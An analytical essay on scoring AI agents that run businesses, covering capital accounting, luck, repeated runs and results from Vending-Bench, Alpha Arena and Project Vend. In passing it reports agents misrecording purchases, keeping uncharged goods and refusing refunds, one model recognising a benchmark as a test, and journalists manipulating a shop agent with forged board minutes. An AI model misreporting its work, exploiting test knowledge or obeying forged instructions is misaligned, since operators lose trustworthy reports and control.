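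It is hard to tell how much the rule changed Saul's spending. The August instruction, at least in the short form the company gives, was simply to make money, and the same model then spent $58 on promotion in three days, down from $99.50 in one day in July. That fits the theory, but the business, the tools and the time limit also changed, and broken payment systems limited Saul's spending.

An operator might adopt such a rule to stop an agent from sitting on its money. In August, an agent that did nothing for 72 hours would have kept its $300 and finished about $51 ahead of the average. Muse came close to doing this when it ordered 6,000 fake page views from a free trial and then, according to etailment, stayed inactive for more than 50 hours. A better remedy is to count leftover cash at face value and set a minimum profit for success. Suleyman's test does this, so an idle agent would finish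 $900,000 short.

### Three ways to draw up the accounts

The simplest account covers only cash, so profit is *W* − *K*. A second also subtracts the cost of computing, *C*, which gives *W* − *K* − *C*. A third subtracts *V*, the value of everything else the operator supplied and didn't get back, then adds what the business owns at the end and deducts what it owes.

| | July, one agent | August, seven agents |
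|---|---|---|
| Starting cash | $350.00 | $2,100.00 |
| Cash only | −$99.50 | −$359.80 |
| Computing | $347.50 (inferred) | $2,833.35 |
| Cash plus computing | −$447.00 | −$3,193.15 |
| Further resources to value | Computer, live app with 61 users, accounts, set-up work | Seven computers, accounts, browsing services, set-up work |

The August agents' lead over Saul disappears if computing counts as part of the starting capital. On cash alone, the August agents kept 83% of their money and Saul kept 72%. With computing included, the August agents finished with 35% of what they received and Saul with 36%.

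Any test of whether an agent could support itself has to count the cost of computing. The average August agent used about $405 worth. If it had paid for this from its own account, at a steady rate and alongside its other spending, it would have run out of money after about 47 hours. The average understates the cost of a full run, because the operator stopped two agents early and most of the others chose to sleep for much of the time. For a company considering an agent as an employee, computing would cost $5.62 an hour, far less than most wages in San Francisco, but the work earned nothing.

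Computing could take a large share of even a $100,000 stake over the months that Suleyman's test allows. Six months would cost about $25,000 at the August rate and about $63,000 at Saul's apparent rate. Neither figure is a forecast, because prices vary widely between models. According to The Decoder, the smallest version of GPT-5.6 costs 80% less than the one Saul used. An operator should therefore publish a run's token count as well as its dollar cost, so that readers can reprice it later.

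A fixed computing bill is easier to cover with more capital. Blockport's *LLM ‘inference tax’ erodes retail Solana bot gains* relays an example from Agent37, a company that advises cryptocurrency traders to use smaller models. Calls to a large model cost about $10 a day while trading made about $2, so the trader lost about $8 a day overall. Agent37 has an interest in this conclusion, but the same arithmetic applies to any fixed bill. If profit grows in proportion to the sum traded and the model's bill stays the same, this trader would break even with five times the capital.

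Free computing also removes any reason to economise. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed mostly with AI agents. When Ratliff joked about a company trip, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours planning it. They used up $30 of computing credit before he shut them down, and the company had not yet made any money. Charging the agents for those messages would at least have counted the waste in their results, although Ratliff's joke prompted it.

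The third account is the most complete and the hardest to compile, because many supplied resources have no invoice. In Building and Exploring's *Can an AI Run a Business?*, a hobbyist gives AI models seed money for a website, offers strategic advice when they ask for it and signs up for services that require a human. He leaves his own time out of the costs because he regards the project as research. That is reasonable for a hobby, but 20 hours of his time at $50 an hour would add $1,000 to the costs, more than three times an August agent's stake.

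An existing product is also hard to value. Saul should be charged for any fall in GutCheck's value during the run, not for its full price, because Bottleneck Labs still had the app afterwards. Saul may well have lowered that value by making the app free and flooding its testers with email, but the closing balance of $250.50 does not include any such loss.

### Rent and stock at two real shops

Rent alone can determine whether Andon Market makes a profit or a loss. At $7,500 a month, a three-year lease comes to $270,000, or 2.7 times the $100,000 that its agent, Luna, had to work with. Suppose the shop makes $5,000 a month before rent. Over three years, it would make $180,000 if someone else paid the rent, but lose $90,000 if it paid the rent itself.

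Luna apparently doesn't pay the store's rent. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Andon Labs will cover rent and operations for three years. Axios describes Andon Labs as an arm of Anthropic, which looks like a mistake, since Dr. Web's *Sechstausend Servietten und kein Toaster* calls it a start-up that also works with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. How the two companies split the rent matters less to the test than whether any of it comes out of Luna's budget. If Luna had to pay the rent, the $100,000 would cover a little over 13 months and leave nothing for stock or wages.

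KTVU reports that Luna expected to make a profit within three months and that the founders thought this unlikely. Without a rule on whether rent counts as a cost, both predictions could turn out to be right.

Counting stock as a cost when it is bought can overstate a shop's loss. Luna spent $15,000 on stock, and the founders told Good Morning America that it had taken $2,000 in revenue. On cash alone, that is a loss of $13,000 before rent and wages, but most of the goods were presumably still on the shelves. If the items sold had cost the shop $1,000, it still held $14,000 of stock and had made a gross profit of $1,000.

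Valuing stock at what the agent paid for it would hide bad purchases. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened on 18 April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins for the small café, and eggs even though it had no kitchen. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said Mona bought the same things again because older orders had dropped out of the model's limited working memory. Valued at cost, the napkins would count as an asset worth the full price Mona paid. The accounts should instead value stock at what the business could realistically get from selling or using it within a period that the operator fixes in advance.

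According to Dr. Web, the café had taken about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of about $21,000. It had therefore spent more than $21,700 if the sales revenue was added to the budget, or more than $16,000 if Andon Labs kept the two separate. Much of the money went on setting up the café, so the remaining balance makes the business look worse than its trading does. For example, a business that spends $10,000 in cash on equipment with a life of five years has used up only about $167 of that equipment after a month.

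A cash balance can also overstate how well a business is doing. Mona agreed to sell 300 codes, each good for a free coffee, for 9,000 kronor. If the buyer paid in advance, the café had the money but still owed 300 coffees. An agent that sold thousands of such codes on the last day of a test could reach almost any target, so the final score has to deduct what the business owes its customers.

### Publicity and friendly customers

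Mona also persuaded a start-up to pay 3,000 kronor to have a pastry named after it for three months. An ordinary new café might struggle to sell that. The start-up was probably paying partly to be associated with a café that was in the news because an AI managed it. Andon Labs had created that attraction before Mona made its first sale.

Andon Market has the same advantage. Sherwood News and Axios both sent reporters, which a new gift shop can't normally expect. Sherwood found books, candles and tungsten cubes on sale. The cubes recall Anthropic's office shop. HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business* recounts how the agent running that shop sold them at a loss after employees encouraged it. Customers who recognize the reference already know about the experiment, so Andon Market seems to have started with a little brand recognition as well as cash.

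Advertising prices give a rough idea of what press coverage is worth. GPT-5.6's agent paid about $1.21 per visitor for 48 visitors, including any that were not real. At that rate, replacing an article that sent 5,000 readers to a shop's website would have cost about $6,000 in advertising, or twenty times the agent's starting capital.

Some of these visitors add to the visitor count but may buy nothing. One man told Axios that he had been trying to "gaslight" Luna. He asked how it set its prices and haggled unsuccessfully over a $75 hoodie. At Anthropic's shop, the employees who gave the agent a ready market also talked it into discounts that lost money. Subtracting their purchases would remove the benefit of having them as customers but leave the losses from those discounts.

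Operators can limit the problem by separately recording sales to their own staff, to journalists and to people who came because of the AI. They can also wait until the run is over to publicize it. Bottleneck Labs published its posts after its runs, so the posts couldn't bring the agents any customers.

Publicity that an agent earns by itself should count among its results. In August, Qwen's agent offered a software developer a free audit in exchange for a mention on X, and he posted that he had found the audit useful. The operator had not supplied the contact or any fame of its own, so the agent deserves credit for the post, regardless of how much it deserves for the invoices.

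In the Running Unattended experiment, the agent sells a $39 guide, and the sales page tells buyers that their money also supports the project. Some of any revenue would therefore be closer to a donation than to payment for the guide. Two days in, the site had earned nothing, though it had 24 visitors that day. Its agent had found another AI that had been selling similar kits in public for about 200 days without any revenue.

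## Time limits, repeated runs and the part played by luck

A business that costs money to set up shows a loss until it has earned that money back. Suppose one agent spends $6,000 fitting out a shop that then makes $100 a day, while another sells a service that costs nothing to set up and makes $20 a day. After 30 days the shop is $3,000 down and the service is $600 up. They draw level on day 75, and after a year the shop is $30,500 up and the service $7,300 up. An operator who sets a 30-day limit therefore makes the service the winner, and may not realise it.

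Limits of one or three days rule out most trade in goods. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a chain of vending machines whose suppliers deliver three days after an order. With that delay, an agent in a 72-hour test would receive its first stock as the test ended. This may be another reason several of Bottleneck Labs' August agents sold services.

### What a time limit has to specify

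"Three months" can mean three calendar months or three months' worth of working hours. Rent depends on the calendar, while a computing bill depends on how much the agent works. Most of the August agents were idle for much of their 72 hours. The models in Nof1's Alpha Arena could not be, because software kept calling each of them for a decision.

A limit on the number of steps can give agents different amounts of simulated time. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had AI models run a simulated vending machine and stopped each run after 2,000 messages, whatever the simulated date. Each tool moved the clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, so the number of days an agent had for selling depended on how it worked. The longest run by OpenAI's o3-mini covered 222 simulated days. In its worst run, the same model stopped calling its tools correctly and spent about 1,300 messages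 announcing that it would move on to the next day, without doing so.

On the scoring date, an agent usually holds unsold goods and owes money. Backlund and Petersson counted unsold stock at its wholesale price. In its best run under this rule, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet piled up products in storage because it ordered new ones when it could have restocked the machine from what it had. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more cash than it started with, and that run didn't have the highest score.

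The current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, counts only the bank balance after one simulated year. Leftover stock is worth nothing, so a good agent has to let its shelves run down in the last weeks. A cash score also rewards an agent for not paying what it owes. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never been charged for, and that the other two models refused to give customers refunds. The operator of a real business could stop trading on the scoring date but keep the books open for another sixty days to charge late invoices and refunds to the run.

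The rules also have to settle who may end a run early. Vending-Bench had a fixed rule that ended a run if the agent couldn't pay the machine's daily fee for ten days in a row. A person watching might have given up on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash when it declared in one run that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, the model noticed the date on a delivery email, had the machine restocked and made some sales.

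An agent may also try to stop early. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread a late delivery as a disaster and decided to close the business, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Real owners do close failing shops to save what is left, so the rules should let an agent do the same and score it on the remaining balance. If an operator has to stop a run for legal reasons, the rules should count the balance on that day and keep the run in the published total.

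### How far luck alone can take an agent

An agent that only gambles can still turn $100,000 into $1 million, and we can calculate a ceiling on how often this will happen. Suppose the agent makes fair bets, which on average neither gain nor lose money. It starts with *K*, can't go into debt and gets no further money. It stops when it has 10*K*, is broke or reaches a deadline, however distant.

Since no single bet changes the average balance, the average at the stopping point is still *K*. Let *p* be the chance that the agent stops because it has reached 10*K*. In every other case its balance is at least zero, so

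*K* ≥ *p* × 10*K* + (1 − *p*) × 0

*p* ≤ 1/10

If 1,000 agents start with $100,000 each, they hold $100 million between them. Fair bets leave that total unchanged on average, and no agent can owe money, so on average at most 100 of them can finish with $1 million.

An agent can reach the ceiling with a single bet that pays ten times the stake and wins one time in ten. It can also use even-money bets. If it doubles its money three times, to $800,000, it stakes only the $200,000 it still needs, and continues this way until it has $1 million or nothing.

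By the same argument, the chance of ever reaching *m* times the starting sum is at most 1/*m*, a result known as Ville's inequality. The chance of being 20% ahead at some point can therefore be as high as 1/1.2, or about 83%. An operator who may stop an open-ended run whenever it is 20% up can publish a profit five times out of six with an agent that has no skill. In the sixth case the agent loses everything, so the average gain is still zero.

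If ten agents try independently for the tenfold gain, each with at most a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, the chance that at least one does so can reach 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. For seven agents, the number in the August test, it can reach 52%, and for 22 agents, 90%.

Trading fees lower the ceiling because they make bets worse than fair. A rising market raises it slightly, to 10.8% if the best available investment would grow by 8% on average during the test.

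Debts the agent can leave unpaid raise the ceiling much more, because someone else bears the losses while the gains stay in the account. Adding money during the test has the same effect. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit (2026) announced a contest between AI teams and human traders in which a team needed about $1,000 to enter and could add funds later. Bybit planned to rank by profit, so a deposit would not count as a gain. But a team with money in reserve could keep betting after a loss that would have forced a team without reserves to stop.

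The chance that at least one of ten agents succeeds also depends on whether their results are independent. If all ten buy the same coin, they win or lose together, and that chance stays at 10% or less. If each instead bets everything on a different number in a ten-number lottery, one is certain to win. In both cases the average number of winners is at most one.

### Counting every attempt

A tenfold gain is fairly good evidence of skill if the operator announced a single run in advance, since luck would produce it at most one time in ten. Luck would produce tenfold gains in both of two independent runs at most one time in a hundred. In ten independent runs, it would produce three or more such gains at most 7% of the time, and four or more at most 1.3% of the time.

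Readers can make these calculations only if they know about every attempt, including the abandoned ones. Suppose an operator starts ten agents, closes seven that are doing badly and reports that one of three reached the target. A reader who believes there were three attempts will put the chance of a lucky success at no more than 27%, but the limit for all ten is 65%. An operator can prevent this mistake by publishing a numbered list of runs before they start, with the rules and closing date for each, and filling in all the balances afterwards.

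An operator cannot list other people's attempts. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* mentions a schoolboy from rural Oklahoma who let ChatGPT manage $100 and beat the market by a wide margin. Many other people may have tried this, and those who lost money would have had little reason to tell anyone.

### Alpha Arena's changing leaders

In the first season of Alpha Arena, which ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models started with $10,000 each. Nof1 announced the closing hour while the season was still under way, a useful precaution because the standings changed a great deal over the 17 days.

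ShiZhen AI's *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%* (2025) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max led on 23 October with a gain of 32%. DeepSeek's model was second with 22%, although it had won only one of its nine trades. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* (2025), describing another point in the contest, reported DeepSeek leading with a gain of 46%. According to ForkLog, DeepSeek was at one point earning over $13,000 net, which would mean an account of more than $23,000 if the figure refers to profit. DeepSeek finished the contest with $10,489.

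Claude Sonnet 4.5's account changed even faster. In a trade that Nof1 uses as an example, it grew from $10,259 to $12,296 in under 16 hours. Three days later it was 12% below its starting sum. The exchange let models trade with leverage, which works like borrowed money. At the account's high point, Claude held positions worth about $91,000, so a 1% move in the prices of its coins would have changed the account by about 7%. The ceiling on luck still applies if the exchange closes losing positions before an account falls below zero, but leverage lets an agent make a large profit or go broke within days.

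Reports of the final balances differ, even with a fixed closing time. ForkLog gives the balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, announced, and adds that the contest's website showed worse results. *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain* gives a second set, with the four losses as percentages.

| Model | Founder's figures | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
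| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | about $6,920 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | about $4,330 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | about $5,470 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | about $3,730 |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports a loss of more than 62% for GPT-5, which supports the second set of figures for that model. The discrepancy between the two sets is large enough to swap Gemini and Grok in the rankings. It may have arisen because some models still held open positions, which people valued at different times.

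Qwen's win is weak evidence of skill. Someone making fair bets can have up to an 82% chance of being 22% ahead at some point, and Qwen was the best of six models. Nof1 had also seen the rankings change between trial runs, and warned against using a single season to name a best model. The average result is more informative than the winner's: by the founder's figures, the six models together lost about 30% of their $60,000, though part of that may reflect falling prices.

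### Four contests at once

Nof1 launched a follow-up called Season 1.5 on 19 November 2025, according to Struct, which listed a prediction market on the winner. The listing showed no end date and tied the payout to the standings when the season "concludes", so people were betting on the standings at a time Nof1 could choose.

Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that eight models traded US technology shares for two weeks in four separate contests, starting each with $10,000. *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*, a school science-fair paper, explains how the instructions differed. One contest used a revised basic prompt with more kinds of data, including news. In another, called Monk, the models had instructions to protect their capital and trade less. In a third, they could see their rank and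 had instructions to aim for first place. The fourth involved high leverage.

Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of the money. xAI's Grok 4.20 did best. Aigazine reports that it gained 34.59% in the contest that showed models their rank and 3.66%, 1.93% and 0.48% in the other three.

The parallel contests also measure how much the instructions matter. Under different instructions, the same model's returns in the same market and fortnight ranged from almost nothing to more than a third. An instruction to come first also encourages gambling, because second place is worth no more than last. Suleyman's target has the same effect on an agent that has fallen behind, because finishing with $900,000 is as much a failure as finishing with nothing.

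Grok made a profit in all four contests. If the six profits had fallen at random among the 32 results, the chance of any one model doing this would have been about 0.3%. But that calculation treats the contests as independent, and they all took place in the same two weeks. A habit that happened to suit technology shares in that period, such as betting on a rise, could have made money in all four. To rule this out, Nof1 would have to repeat the contest in other weeks, since more contests in the same two weeks would have the same problem.

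Business Standard also cites the blog Flat Circle, which followed 11 such contests. Every contest had at least one model that made money, but the median model made money in only two. This is roughly what one would expect if many of the winners were lucky, and anyone who reads only about winners will get the wrong impression of the field.

Season 1.5 seems to be the most recent so far. On 27 November 2026, *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), on the Chinese portal 新浪网, reviewed Alpha Arena as a two-season experiment.

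### Vending-Bench, a market that can run again

An operator can restart a simulated market as often as they like, whereas nobody can replay two weeks of the real stock market with a different trader. In the original Vending-Bench, each agent began with $500 and paid $2 a day for its vending machine. It found suppliers, ordered goods by email and set prices, while software generated the suppliers' replies and the customers' purchases. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times.

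Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final net worth, $2,218. In its worst run, it sold nothing, lost only the daily fees and finished with $476. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of five runs, while o3-mini did so in four of five but averaged only $907. A test with one run per model could therefore easily have ranked o3-mini first.

An average can also hide how rarely a model succeeds. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572, a small profit, but four of its five runs failed within days without selling anything. If those four ended with between $476 and $500 each, the fifth must have ended with between about $860 and $955. An operator who ran this model once would most likely have seen it fail completely, and one who published only the best run would have reported a success.

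The simulation also let Backlund and Petersson change one condition at a time for GPT-4o mini. With $100 at the start instead of $500, the model sold far fewer items. A larger balance also gives the model more time, since at a daily fee of $2, $100 lasts 50 days without sales and $500 lasts 250. Starting with $2,500 raised sales slightly, though the runs varied too much for a firm conclusion. Removing the daily fee didn't raise sales, and the model tended to wait idly for the next day.

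The human baseline was a single person who played for five hours, with no prior knowledge of the task, and finished with $844. Every model's worst run finished with less. The person thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played, but one run can't confirm this or show how much results vary between people.

Run length also affected the comparison, as o3-mini beat the person on the final score mainly because it had more days. The person earned about $5.14 a day over 67 simulated days. The average o3-mini run earned about $3.80 a day over roughly 107 days, judging by the paper's figures for when sales stopped.

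Vending-Bench 2 removes that problem by running every agent for one simulated year, though a run ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. Agents still start with $500, and the fee is still $2. Andon Labs has added suppliers who overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

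OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515. In the September 2026 tests, Andon Labs ran three newer models six times each. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Computing for a year's run cost $104 with Sol and $810 with Astra. If each agent had to pay for its own computing, Astra's lead over Sol would shrink from $1,087 to $381.

Andon Labs prints a margin beside each average on its leaderboard but doesn't define it. Claude Opus 5 has $11,182 ± $2,094 and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, has $10,937 ± $1,181, a gap too small to be meaningful under any usual definition of the margin. The definition does matter for Astra's lead over Opus 5, where Astra's margin is ± $1,074. If the margins are standard deviations between five runs, the lead is about four times its standard error, the typical error in such a difference. If they are standard errors of the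 averages, the lead is less than twice its standard error, and a few more runs would be worth paying for.

A drawback of repeatable tests is that models can learn about them. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays Andon Labs' report that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a test and recalled from the paper how the simulation sets demand. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, placed only orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and came twelfth. Its suspicion may have cost it money, but another model could use knowledge of the test to score higher than it would in a real business.

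### Comparison runs

The ten leading models on Vending-Bench 2 all average more than 14 times their starting balance, above the tenfold gain that Suleyman asks for. In a fair game, the chance of a tenfold gain through luck is at most one in ten, but that limit doesn't apply here because the game favours the player. Customers pay more than the wholesale price, so anyone who keeps the machine full at sensible prices will make money. Comparing the models' earnings with those of a simple routine is therefore more useful than checking whether they reach the tenfold target.

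Shi and colleagues compared five AI models with a fixed set of rules for running vending machines. The agents ran 20 simulated machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The rules restocked each site weekly, ordered according to recent sales and adjusted prices by trial, using only information that the agents could also see.

| | Final net assets (yuan) | Multiple of starting cash |
|---|---|---|
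| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 7.7 |
| Fixed rules | 210,970 | 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 2.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 2.3 |

All 15 runs, three per model, made a profit, but only GPT-6.1 Sol appears to have added anything beyond what the fixed rules earned. It beat them in all three runs. Claude more than doubled its money in six months, which would look like a success without the fixed rules for comparison.

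The fixed rules' result varied by only about 1% when the simulation used different random numbers, while Kimi K3's varied by 46% between runs that began from the same random seed. Most of Kimi K3's variation therefore came from its own decisions rather than luck in the simulated market. A real market would add more luck. Shi and colleagues also chose the profit margins and customers' sensitivity to prices themselves, so the gap between the rules and the models may be different on real machines.

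A test that uses human helpers needs a comparison run in which a weaker model has the same helpers. If an older model ran Andon Market with the same staff, board and lease and did equally well, the newer model's ability would explain little of the shop's results. In the simulation, where nobody helps, Andon Labs found that Grok 4.3 finished the year with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537, so the difference must come from the models. Andon Market has no such comparison, and a second shop would be expensive. A cheaper version would alternate the two models month by month in the same shop, though each would start with the stock and customers the other had left.

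For a firm deciding whether to use an agent, the right comparison is a person with the same resources, including the time limit, tools, advice and publicity. One person isn't enough, since skill varies at least as much among shopkeepers as among models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the simulated year, about four times Astra's score. An ordinary person might earn far less.

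Trading contests with human entrants don't yet offer a clean comparison either. MPost's *Digital Quant 2026 Launches Groundbreaking AI-Powered Cross-Asset Trading Championship* (2026), a promotional article, describes a contest lasting more than 60 days, in which three AI teams were among the top nine of 27 after one week. The leading team's profit of about $36,700 was a return of 22.69%, which implies capital of about $162,000. The average team had about $227,000, so the entrants evidently started with different sums.

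An index fund, which holds all the shares in a market index, is the cheapest comparison and suits trading agents best. If an agent gains 5% while the index rises 6%, the money would have earned more in the fund. Business Standard points out that most funds actively managed by human professionals also lag the market. The comparison is no help in a small, short test, because $300 growing at 8% a year would earn about 20 cents in 72 hours.

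## Permitted tools and changes made during a run

When an agent fails to make money, the fault may lie with the model, its scaffolding or a permission that the operator withheld. Anthropic's report on the first phase of Project Vend has examples of all three. A customer offered the agent $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. The agent could search the web but only promised to keep the request in mind, so the missed $85 was the model's fault. The agent also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, partly because the inventory system in its scaffolding didn't always show what an item had cost. And it couldn't bargain with outside suppliers, whatever its skill, because its email tool couldn't reach them.

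The final balance combines all these faults, and readers can begin to separate them only if they know which tools the agent had.

### Four kinds of tools

Information tools, such as a search engine or a record of past sales, affect how well an agent can make decisions. Communication tools determine whom it can sell to and who can influence it. Spending tools let it buy things without going through a person. A fourth kind lets it change its own set-up, for example by writing a program, setting itself reminders or editing its instructions.

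Andon Labs has given its agents very different combinations of these. Bengt, an assistant in the company's office, has the most generous one, which founders Petersson and Backlund describe in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview.

| Agent | Information | Communication | Spending | Own set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, phase one | Web search | Chat with customers, email to Andon Labs only | Orders through Andon Labs | Notes |
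| Office shop, phase two | Browser, customer database, purchase costs | Feedback forms and a channel to a supervising agent added | Could collect payments but not make them | Reminders added |
| Bengt | Internet, camera | Unlimited email, phone number | No limit | Terminal for writing code |

An extra permission can make an agent's other permissions more useful. When Andon Labs asked Bengt to train a face recognition model on the staff, Bengt used its spending tool to get information by offering to buy Backlund something from Amazon if he would stand in front of the camera. When Andon Labs told it to make a small sum of money, Bengt signed up to TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, as both a worker and a customer, and looked for price differences to exploit. The shop's agent couldn't have tried this in phase one, whatever model it ran on.

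### Project Vend's first phase

Andon Labs built the first version of the office shop in about three days. The founders told Latent Space that they reused nearly all the code from Vending-Bench and replaced the simulated customers with real ones. They expected the agent to study sales figures and choose snacks accordingly. Anthropic's employees instead used the chat to order specialty items, so the agent spent much of its time handling these orders, which its tools weren't designed for.

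Andon Labs' staff secretly played the wholesaler, so they set the prices that the agent, which Anthropic named Claudius, had to pay. If they charged the retail price they had paid, Claudius's costs were higher than a wholesaler's customer would face. If they left out delivery, the costs were too low. Either way, the profit or loss of Claudius's shop depended partly on a pricing decision hidden from Claudius.

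Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly* says that Claudius started with $1,000 and had less than $800 after a month. Anthropic's chart shows the steepest fall when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes, which it then sold at a loss. Claudius also told customers for a while to pay into an account that didn't exist. It raised a price because of strong demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge next to it had the same drink for free.

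### The second phase

Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions for the second phase, according to its December 2025 report. Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced Sonnet 3.7. Claudius got a database of customers and orders, an inventory system that always showed what Claudius had paid, and a browser for comparing prices and suppliers. It could also send payment links to collect money before ordering an item. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. According to Latent Space, Andon Labs also split Claudius into parallel branches, because a single agent had served customers badly when it had to switch between ten conversations.

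Anthropic still withheld access to payments so that Claudius would have to check with a person before every purchase. This can't explain why the second phase went better than the first, since Claudius couldn't pay anyone directly in the first phase either. But it does limit what we can learn from the profits about Claudius alone, because the person could stop bad purchases and Anthropic didn't publish how often that happened. A later version of the agent could buy from Amazon by itself.

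The published financial results are mostly charts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes one covering March to December 2025, with heavy losses in April and May and a profit every week from October. The chart combines all the locations, which by then included a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. A new agent called Clothius designed merchandise, including a branded stress ball with a profit margin of over 40% and hats that sold at a loss of about 50%. Some tungsten cubes also became profitable, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine. A full account would include the use of that machine as an expense of the shop.

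Anthropic added an AI manager, called Seymour Cash, hoping it would curb Claudius's generosity. After that, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved nearly 90% of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently and refused over a hundred.

Whether this helped depends on amounts that Anthropic didn't publish. If the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and ten refunds of $20 each month, cutting the discounts to 20 would save $160 a month, but tripling the refunds would cost another $400. Anthropic suspected that the shop became profitable in spite of Seymour. In one message, Seymour reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of the correct $12,350.80.

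### What the improvement shows

The second phase shows that this kind of business can make money when an AI agent makes the daily decisions and people check its purchases. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Anthropic says the two phases weren't completely separate, because the team kept changing the set-up throughout.

Suppose an old model with old tools loses $50 a week and a new model with new tools makes $100 a week. The $150 gain could come entirely from the tools, entirely from the model or only from the combination. To find out, an operator would have to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools. Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions and management, which allows 16 combinations of old and new, and it tried only a few of them.

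Customers' behavior changed too. Anthropic says that its employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, which would have raised profits even with no other change. A trial at the Wall Street Journal, which Joanna Stern describes in an article republished by To Vima, shows how much customer pressure could matter. The trial began in late 2025 with Sonnet 3.7, and journalists talked Claudius into setting every price to zero. The business was soon more than $1,000 in the red. After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added Seymour. The agents enforced prices for a while, until a reporter showed them forged minutes in which a board suspended all profit-making. They accepted the minutes and made everything free again.

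The newsroom trial can't separate the effects of the model and the manager either, because both changed on the same day, and by then the journalists had also had a week's practice. But the same model and manager that gave everything away in the newsroom made steady profits in Anthropic's offices at around the same time, so the profits depended heavily on customers who had mostly stopped trying to make the shop fail.

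Permissions also make it harder to attribute the newsroom's losses to Claudius alone. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase without approval. It bought a PlayStation 5, which costs several hundred dollars. If the limit was working, a person must have allowed that purchase and shares the blame for it.

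In June 2026, Petersson told Lichtenberg that he didn't think people could run the vending business much better than the agent. He gave no figures for a person doing the same job. Around 25 Fortune journalists had just tried a related agent, Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they hadn't been, and then ordered everything the night before the conference.

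Anthropic had a good reason to keep changing the set-up of Project Vend. It can argue that the project was never a benchmark, because it called Project Vend a "free-form experiment" and wanted to discover what unexpected situations would arise. It would have learned little from watching the same agent sell cubes at a loss for nine months. But in the same report, Anthropic asks whether Claudius's ability to run a shop had improved as quickly as AI models in general, and says the numbers "largely speak for themselves". Those numbers can't show how much the model improved, because a better inventory system would raise profits even if the model stayed the same.

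### How much scaffolding matters in controlled tests

Researchers have separated models from scaffolding, often called a "harness", more carefully in coding tests, but their results conflict. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models. But *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which tested four models on long chains of coding requests, found that none of three alternative harnesses raised any model's success rate. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task.

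The type of work may explain some of the conflict. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models match across different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, where they use websites. The second estimate is very uncertain, ranging from almost zero to 0.58. Still, an agent that runs a shop spends much of its time on websites, so coding results may understate how much its scaffolding matters.

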